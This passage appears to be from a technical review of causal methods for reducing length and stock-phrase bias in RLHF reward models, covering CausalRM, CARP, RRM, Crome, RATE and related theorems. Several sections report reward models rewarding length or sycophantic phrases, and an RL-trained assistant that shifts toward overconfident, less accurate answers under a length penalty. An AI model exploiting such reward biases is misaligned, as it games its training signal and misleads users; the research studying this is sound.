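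The measure of length bias was the standard deviation of average scores across groups of chosen responses, grouped by length. It was 0.03 for CausalRM and 0.09 for a reward model with Wang and colleagues' MMD penalty on length. Because this check uses only chosen responses, it holds the label fixed, even though the stated goal is marginal invariance. It also pools different problems. The ordinary reward models gave lower scores to longer solutions, which may be partly because harder problems need longer solutions and the correctness of those solutions is more difficult to judge. Equal average scores across lengths are therefore not quite the same as invariance.

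Their dialogue test uses the same design as the phrase experiment. They added "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of chosen and 20% of rejected responses in HH-RLHF and trained reward models on the result. They then tested the models on pairs where each response had a 30% chance of receiving the phrase, whether it was chosen or rejected.

| Reward model | Accuracy on HH-RLHF | Accuracy on other benchmarks |
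|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 59.2% | 53.9% |
| MMD penalty | 67.1% | 57.9% |
| CausalRM | 70.6% | 61.2% |

This is a better test than counting phrases in an assistant's output, because it measures the reward model directly and would reveal overcorrection. But it can't show which invariance condition is right. The label again determined the phrase, so the theory favours the label-conditional penalty, but Yang and colleagues don't say which MMD penalty they used. If they used the marginal one, the comparison understates what the label-conditional penalty could achieve.

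Removing only the adversary lowered accuracy on the HH-RLHF part of this test to 67.3%, and removing only the limits on information lowered it to 46.0%. The limits may account for much of the method's accuracy. A stock phrase carries little information that a reader would miss, but the results don't show how the limits separate such phrases from useful content.

Yang and colleagues also tested whether the reward responds to correctness, since a reward model could pass every invariance test without doing so. They replaced the final answer in correct mathematics solutions with a wrong one and left the rest unchanged. CausalRM's score fell in 86.1% of cases, compared with 65.0% for the ordinary model. The reverse edit raised CausalRM's score in 86.6% of cases and the ordinary model's in 63.7%.

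### Predicting the prompt from the response

Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, call their approach "anti-causal", but they use the term in a different sense. Their method, CARP, assumes that each prompt contains an intention that helps to cause the response. CARP works backwards from the response to the prompt, so it predicts a cause from its effect.

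This graph does not include the preference label. A user's intention can shape two responses that a reader then compares, in which case the text still comes before the label. The user's intention also differs from that of the tutor in the earlier example, who had a different aim for each explanation. Both responses in a preference pair normally answer the same prompt, so the intention behind the prompt can't alone determine which one is chosen.

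To build the predictor, Lu and colleagues collected 20,000 prompts with four responses each, three of them from different language models. They trained a linear decoder to reconstruct an embedding of the prompt from a simplified representation of a response. The idea is that the four responses share the prompt's intention, while habits such as verbosity vary between them and average out.

This relies on their assumption that such habits are independent of the prompt and its intention. Length probably violates this assumption, because some questions need longer answers than others. A decoder could then use length as a clue to the prompt, and averaging over several responses wouldn't remove that clue. The problem seems to have been small in their data, since the decoder's error had almost no linear correlation with response length (r = 0.0095).

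The decoder's squared error, s, measures how far a response strays from its prompt. Lu and colleagues add it to the usual loss:

loss = −log σ(r(T_chosen) − r(T_rejected) + k(s_chosen − s_rejected)).

The sum r + ks must now fit the preferences that r alone would normally fit. The trained reward is therefore the ordinary reward minus ks, if the model is flexible enough to represent it. In effect, CARP lowers the reward for responses that stray from the prompt. It enforces neither marginal nor label-conditional independence.

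The decoder was good at recognising padding and flattery. Lu and colleagues had a language model rewrite 300 chosen responses to be longer or more sycophantic, and the decoder's error was lower for the original in 87.7% of cases. But it did no better than chance (48.7%) at telling chosen responses from rejected ones. They present this as a sign that the decoder adds information the labels lack. The chance-level result also weakens their argument that CARP strengthens the effect of the prompt's intention, because that argument relies on chosen responses usually matching the intention better than rejected ones. In the training data, chosen responses matched it only slightly better.

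With a 9-billion-parameter model, CARP raised accuracy on RewardBench from 83.22% to 86.83%. Most of the gain came from reasoning (82.88% to 89.87%) and difficult chat questions (63.37% to 68.86%). With a 2-billion-parameter model, CARP raised overall accuracy from 72.46% to 74.54%, but a rival method based on artificially augmented data reached 75.51%. Lu and colleagues chose k by its performance on RewardBench, so these gains are probably somewhat overstated.

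Their most relevant test of invariance used 100 helpfulness examples. They had a language model lengthen each chosen response and then shorten the lengthened version, keeping the content the same. An indifferent reward model should favour each version about half the time. On their measure, the ordinary 9-billion-parameter model scored 24.6%, a strong preference for one version, while CARP scored 48.0%. CARP also preferred the lengthened response to one that drifted off topic 64.2% of the time, compared with 50.0% for the ordinary model.

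Accuracy on safety questions fell from 89.73% to 88.24%. The best response to a harmful request is often a refusal, which departs from what the user intended. Lu and colleagues limit the drop by switching off the extra term when the chosen response departs much further from the prompt than the rejected one.

The results for CausalRM and CARP show that reward models can become less sensitive to length or stock phrases without anyone specifying how the labels arose. Neither method's experiments compare text-first with label-first versions of the same data, so they don't show whether these gains depend on causal direction.

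## What an independence condition cannot guarantee

A reward model can still respond to length even if its designer knows exactly how the preference pairs arose, chooses the right independence condition, and enforces it perfectly. This is because the condition is necessary for invariance but not sufficient. Fawkes and Evans studied how far from invariant a score can be while still satisfying the condition.

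### Same data, different responses

Their smallest example has two binary variables, and the first affects the second. We can take the first to be the nuisance, length (long or short), and the second to be the score (high or low). Every response belongs to one of four types, depending on how it would score at each length. The table shows three possible populations. In all of them, chance alone decides which responses are long.

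| | Length never matters | Length sometimes matters | Length always matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| High at either length | 50% | 25% | 0% |
| Low at either length | 50% | 25% | 0% |
| High only if long | 0% | 25% | 50% |
| High only if short | 0% | 25% | 50% |
| Long responses that score high | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Short responses that score high | 50% | 50% | 50% |

A dataset shows only the last two rows, which are identical for the three populations, so no amount of extra data would distinguish them. The score is independent of length in all three, yet changing the length would change no scores in the first population and every score in the third.

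In the third population, half of the questions are simple, whatever the length of the answer. The reward model's score is an exclusive-or of length and simplicity, so long answers to complex questions and short answers to simple ones score high, and the rest score low. Half of the answers at each length therefore score high, but changing any answer from long to short, or from short to long, flips its score.

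If the designer had recorded which questions were simple, they could detect the flaw in this reward by comparing lengths within each kind of question, as the adjustment-set rule requires. In Fawkes and Evans's version, the second input is unrecorded noise, so the designer cannot make this comparison.

The condition does guarantee a weaker form of invariance. Fawkes and Evans prove that if the variables held fixed form a valid adjustment set, independence is equivalent to invariance of the score distribution. Setting every response to "long" would then produce the same distribution of scores within each group as setting every response to "short", although individual responses could still swap scores.

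Veitch and colleagues acknowledged this gap in 2021 and described two more ways a score can pass while depending on the nuisance. Some values of the nuisance may be missing from the training data, so a model whose score doesn't depend on length up to 800 words might still reward it at 2,000. The causal graph may also omit a common cause of the nuisance and the text. In the earlier example, where the reward's length preference is hidden in each prompt's offset, the prompt is the omitted cause.

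### No limit on the gap

Fawkes and Evans prove that no set of independence conditions puts a lower limit on the probability that a score stays the same when the nuisance changes, even if the score has only two values. This also holds for any non-constant score computed from the text, such as a reward model's score.

They also prove that among the discrete causal models satisfying the conditions, the invariant ones have measure zero. In the example above, the share of responses that length can't affect may be anything from 0 to 1, and the reward is invariant only if that share is exactly 1. A share drawn at random from that range would almost surely not be 1. Training doesn't draw reward models at random, so the theorem can't be used to predict whether a particular one is invariant. But it does mean that passing an independence test is a poor reason to conclude that a reward is invariant.

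They also show that in almost all discrete causal models, a function is invariant only if it uses no variable that the nuisance affects. If length affects every input to the reward model, only a constant score is invariant, and T_core contains no information.

In one of their examples of an exception, a coin toss sets a number to 0 or 1, and the nuisance, when present, adds 2. Adding 2 doesn't change whether the number is odd or even, so a function that depends only on parity is invariant. The meaningless suffixes in Veitch and colleagues' star-rating experiment are similar, because deleting them recovers the original text exactly. If the nuisance in the coin example sometimes added 1 instead of 2, the function would no longer be invariant.

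A writer limited to 90 words picks different facts and phrases from one with 400, so little in the text may be unaffected by length. The correctness of the final answer to a mathematics problem might be an exception. For most other qualities, a realistic aim is a score that changes little with length, but a designer cannot tell from the theorems or the conditions how close a given model has come to this.

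Veitch and colleagues reply that the gap is a basic limitation of data without counterfactuals, and that the condition is in some sense the closest available proxy. They also point to their experiments, including the suffix test, where enforcing the right condition worked well.

This is good evidence that a trained network needn't learn an exclusive-or. But an exclusive-or involving a meaningless suffix would do little to help a network fit the labels, whereas one involving length might. The earlier reward that favoured long stories and short summaries could escape the penalty and, if readers had the same preferences, fit the labels better than an invariant reward. The suffix test also relied on the counterfactuals that the condition was meant to replace.

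### Recovering the unaffected part of the text

One response is to try to recover T_core itself. Ng and colleagues assume that an invertible function maps all the hidden variables, including the "bias-free" ones from the previous section, to the text. They prove that if a model of this form reproduces the joint distribution of text and nuisance, it recovers the bias-free variables up to an invertible recoding.

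The proof needs an assumption called sufficient variability. Any event that depends on the hidden variables affected by the nuisance must have a different probability for at least two values of the nuisance. This assumes away cancellation, and it is very demanding. Suppose the nuisance is length, and the amount of filler is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, averaging 0 in short answers and 1 in long ones. The chance that it falls between 0 and 1 is 34% at both lengths, so the assumption, taken literally, fails even in this simple case. A reward for filler in that range would depend on an affected variable and still be independent of length.

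Ng and colleagues train a network to compress each text into two sets of variables and reconstruct the text from them. Training penalizes any dependence between the first set and the nuisance, and the reward model takes only the first set as input. On artificial data with known hidden variables, the recovered and true bias-free variables predicted each other with an average R² of 0.83, where 1 would be perfect.

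Their definition imposes the marginal condition, which suits text-first data without selection, but the data in their sycophancy test are different. They added "Yes, you are right." to 80% of preferred responses when the user's suggestion was correct and to 20% of rejected responses when it was wrong, so the label determined where the phrase went. If the two kinds of prompt are equally common, 80% of responses with the phrase are correct, compared with 40% of those without it. Correctness therefore depends statistically on the phrase, which means that correctness itself isn't bias-free by the paper's definition.

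The method still did better than the alternatives. When Ng and colleagues varied how often the phrase accompanied correct answers at test time, the lowest accuracy was 63% for their method, 54% for Wang and colleagues' penalty and 47% for an ordinary reward model. In a test with concepts in shoe reviews, the figures were 60%, 34% and 31%. The penalty enforces independence only approximately, so the compressed variables may have kept some information about correctness. A version for label-first data would require independence among responses with the same label, but Ng and colleagues don't develop one.

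### What true counterfactuals would allow

The other response is to obtain counterfactual pairs and train on them. Suppose a designer had every response in both a long and a short version, identical in everything that length doesn't affect. The designer could label each such pair a tie and add the loss

−½ [log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)],

where Δ is the difference between the two scores. This loss is smallest, at about 0.69, when the scores are equal. It rises to 0.81 if they differ by one point in either direction and to 1.13 if they differ by two. The exclusive-or reward would do badly, because every pair has a large difference even though the differences average to zero.

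With pairs of texts and their counterfactuals, a designer would not need to choose between the marginal and label-conditional independence conditions. Causal direction, common causes and filters matter to that choice because they determine which texts end up with which labels and lengths. Comparing a text with its own counterfactual avoids this problem because both share the same history. The comparison would directly test the definition of invariance, but only for the texts in the dataset.

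Nobody has these pairs for length, so researchers ask language models to write them. Reber, Richardson and colleagues, including Veitch, measured the errors in such rewrites in *RATE* (2024). When they asked GPT-4o to change only the sentiment of a text, it nearly always corrected the typos too. They also had responses from HH-RLHF rewritten to the opposite sentiment and then back. Perfect rewrites would have restored the original distribution of rewards, but the distribution shifted.

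When a rewrite changes more than the intended attribute, one remedy is to rewrite it again and compare the two rewrites, instead of comparing the first with the original. Suppose a reward model ignores length but deducts half a point for typos, and a long original contains some. A rewrite that shortens the text and also fixes the typos scores half a point higher, which looks like a preference for short answers. Lengthening that rewrite gives a second text without typos, so the two rewrites score the same.

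Reber and colleagues prove that RATE gives the correct average effect under two assumptions. The accidental changes made in rewriting must not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and they must add to the reward separately from everything else. Length probably violates the first assumption, because a model asked to lengthen an answer may add facts, while one asked to shorten it may drop them. RATE also estimates only an average, so its estimate would be zero for the exclusive-or reward. A designer should also look at the spread of the individual differences.

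### Three ways to make training pairs

Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, assume that a preference can come from a "contextual signal", meaning how well a response answers its prompt, or from an "artifact" such as length or formatting, which doesn't depend on the prompt. To separate the two without rewriting, they pair prompts with responses to other prompts. They label a response written for the prompt as better than one written for another prompt, and label two responses written for other prompts as a tie.

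This yields 14 new comparisons for every original one. They scored a random half of these with an ordinary reward model and kept those where its predicted probability was off by at least 0.2, which expanded 700,000 pairs to 2.4 million. Accuracy on RewardBench rose from 80.61% to 84.15%, but accuracy on reasoning fell from 94.58% to 90.62%. They also used DPO to train assistants on responses ranked by each reward model. The length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 was 52.49% with the new reward model and 33.46% with the ordinary one.

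Liu and colleagues claim that training on these pairs removes the causal arrow from the artifact to the label. Lamparth and colleagues note that this guarantee depends on the assumed graph and on the rule that off-topic responses lose. The training could also fail in practice, because a reward model can easily tell an off-topic response from a relevant one. It could ignore length when a response is off topic and still favour the longer of two relevant responses, as the original judges did. The ties, which train indifference most directly, seem to have contributed little. Without them, the adjusted win rate was 51.73%.

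The filter may explain part of the effect on length. If the ordinary reward model scored long responses too highly, its errors would often be cases where a short, relevant response should have scored above a long, irrelevant one. Keeping those cases would add pairs in which the shorter response is preferred. The chosen responses in the expanded dataset were shorter on average than the rejected ones, whereas in the original data the chosen response was the longer of the two in about 60% of pairs. This offsets the judges' preference for longer responses on average, but that alone does not make the score invariant to length.

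*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) introduces Crome, a method that edits the qualities that should matter instead of the nuisance. Crome asks a language model which attributes make a good answer to a given question, such as accuracy or relevance. The language model then rewrites a response to improve or worsen one attribute, and the better version becomes the chosen response. To make the reward model indifferent to everything else, Crome also attaches pairs of answers to an unrelated question and labels each pair a tie.

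Srivastava and colleagues trained three reward models from Gemma 2 9B on UltraFeedback and tested them on RewardBench:

| Training data | Overall | Difficult chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pairs | 81.22% | 63.64% | 77.48% | 85.88% |
| With RRM's pairs | 82.54% | 71.05% | 74.70% | 87.27% |
| With Crome's pairs | 87.84% | 72.30% | 87.14% | 94.39% |

Crome also did better on 21 of 23 changes that should not affect a ranking, such as paraphrasing or irrelevant text. These gains may not come from invariance alone, because the edited pairs also give the model many new examples of good and bad answers. However, leaving out the ties reduced robustness.

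The theory behind Crome assumes perfect edits and nuisances that don't change when a good attribute does. Srivastava and colleagues recognise that real attributes don't always meet this assumption. Making an answer clearer may make it longer, for example, so length can predict the label in the edited pairs. They attach the same pairs to unrelated questions to try to counteract this. They also tried rewriting the rejected answer to match the chosen one's content while keeping its own style, then labelling the two a tie. This comes closer to a true counterfactual pair and gave the best results on the robustness test, though not on RewardBench.

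In *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens*, Kim, Oh and Lee (2025) took 50,000 pairs in which the longer response had won. They used GPT-4o-mini to make variants that keep the meaning but change the length, for instance by adding or removing filler, and variants that keep the length but make the content worse.

They then ranked the original pairs with a reward model and checked whether its preference reversed when the length changed. For 47.43% of pairs, it reversed in more than half of the comparisons, and they classed these pairs as length-biased. Every pair came from cases where the longer response had won, so this figure isn't an estimate for preference data in general. Some reversals may also have occurred because the edit removed something useful.

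Suppose A is a long response that beat B but loses to B when shortened to B's length. Kim and colleagues train the reward model to prefer B to the shortened A, and to prefer A to a version of A with the same length but worse content. They never label A and its shortened version a tie, so their training doesn't directly require the two to score the same.

The main test measured the reward model's accuracy on human-judged pairs in which the preferred response was much shorter. Accuracy rose from 24.9% to 49.3%. Guessing would score about 50%, so the result shows that the preference for long answers largely disappeared, but not that the model became good at judging content. Its average on RewardBench also stayed near chance, at 48.6% before and 50.6% after. Even so, training an assistant on the new reward model instead of the old one raised its length-adjusted win rate against a Llama 2 model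 from 18.97% to 37.18% and made its answers about half as long.

### Edited pairs have a direction too

Adding pairs written to fit a label brings anticausal data into a dataset whose labels may all have come from judgments of finished responses. In Crome, the decision to improve or worsen a response comes before the new text is written, and the same is true when Kim and colleagues make a response worse. Their pairs of B and a shortened A are causal, because a reward model labels the texts after they are written. One augmented dataset can therefore contain data from both directions and also be filtered.

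Suppose the longer response wins 60% of judged pairs, and edits that improve an answer make it longer 80% of the time. In an equal mixture of judged pairs and edit pairs, the longer response wins 70% of the time. A reward model that could detect only length would give the longer response a lead of log(0.7/0.3), or 0.85 points, compared with 0.41 on the judged pairs alone. Adding as many ties as there are other pairs would only reduce the lead to 0.41.

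As with other mixed datasets, any independence penalty therefore needs a separate term for the edited pairs. Tie pairs that differ only in the nuisance don't raise this problem, because they have no winner and the tie loss already trains for what the penalty is supposed to approximate.

### When optimization moves to another bias

A reward that is invariant to length may still have other biases, and these can appear in an assistant trained on it. In one form of this problem, which Lamparth and colleagues call "reward bias substitution", a correction reduces one bias, and the assistant then changes in the direction of another without becoming better.

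They demonstrated this by training Llama 3.2 3B with reinforcement learning, where the reward was a standard reward model's score minus λ points for every 100 tokens. They tested three values of λ, with four runs each. The table compares the runs with no deduction to those with the largest deduction.

| Measure | λ = 0 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
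| Chance that a correct answer is stated more confidently than a wrong one | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open-ended trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

The length deduction shortened the responses as intended, but the assistant became more confident and less accurate on trivia questions. Its accuracy on a multiple-choice test didn't change, so that test alone would not have revealed the problem. Without the deduction, confidence and trivia accuracy stayed at their original levels, so the deduction probably caused the changes. Lamparth and colleagues suggest that penalising length discourages hedging, which takes up words. Shorter answers may also leave less room for reasoning, and the experiment doesn't separate these explanations. Because a fixed deduction can overcorrect, the experiment also doesn't test a reward that satisfies either independence condition.

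The theorem of Lamparth and colleagues is more general. They construct four situations in which a fixed set of audit responses has the same scores before and after the correction, the same measured features, and the same true quality, but the trained assistants turn out differently. In the first, the correction succeeds. In the second, the assistant improves but a different bias also shifts. In the other two, the assistant gets worse or fails to improve, in one case with a shift in another bias and in the other because the correction removed something useful. Any benchmark computed from the audit responses gives the same result in all four situations.

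Only the assistant's starting point differs between them. A small calculation shows why it matters. Suppose length and confidence are normally distributed in the starting assistant's responses, and the reward is a weighted sum of the two, with weights g_L and g_C. Under the ideal training result given earlier, the average level of confidence changes by

[Cov(L, C) · g_L + Var(C) · g_C] / β,

where L is length, C is confidence and β is the strength of the restraint. Setting g_L to zero removes the first term. If longer answers are less confident, so that the covariance is −0.5, and g_L and β are both 1, the correction raises average confidence by 0.5. If longer answers are more confident by the same amount, it lowers confidence by 0.5. The covariance belongs to the starting assistant, and a separate audit dataset needn't reveal it.

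Exchanging the two features in the same formula shows that the length of an assistant's responses can change even when the reward gives length no weight, because length may be correlated with another feature that raises the reward. Whether responses get longer after training doesn't establish whether the reward depends on length.

Lamparth and colleagues prove that evaluators can tell the four outcomes apart by adding responses from assistants trained with and without the correction, and measuring true quality and every other relevant bias. This follows closely from how they define the outcomes, and true quality is hard to measure outside tasks with checkable answers. But they also give useful practical advice, which is to train briefly against the corrected reward, or use it to pick the best of several responses, with at least two starting models. Evaluators should report changes in length,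 confidence and sycophancy as well as correctness. They should also report the scale of the scores, since doubling every score leaves all rankings unchanged but has the same effect on training as halving β.

Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published corrections, and none reported enough to establish success by this standard. Seventeen had been evaluated on trained assistants, either originally or in a re-evaluation. True quality fell in at least one setting for five of these, and none had tracked the other biases adequately. Even a complete report would cover only the biases it listed.

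Tests on a trained assistant and tests with rewritten pairs measure different things, so a designer needs both. Rewriting the trained assistant's responses at different lengths and comparing their scores would show whether the reward is still insensitive to length on the texts that training has made common. Those texts may be quite unlike the ones on which the designer enforced the condition.
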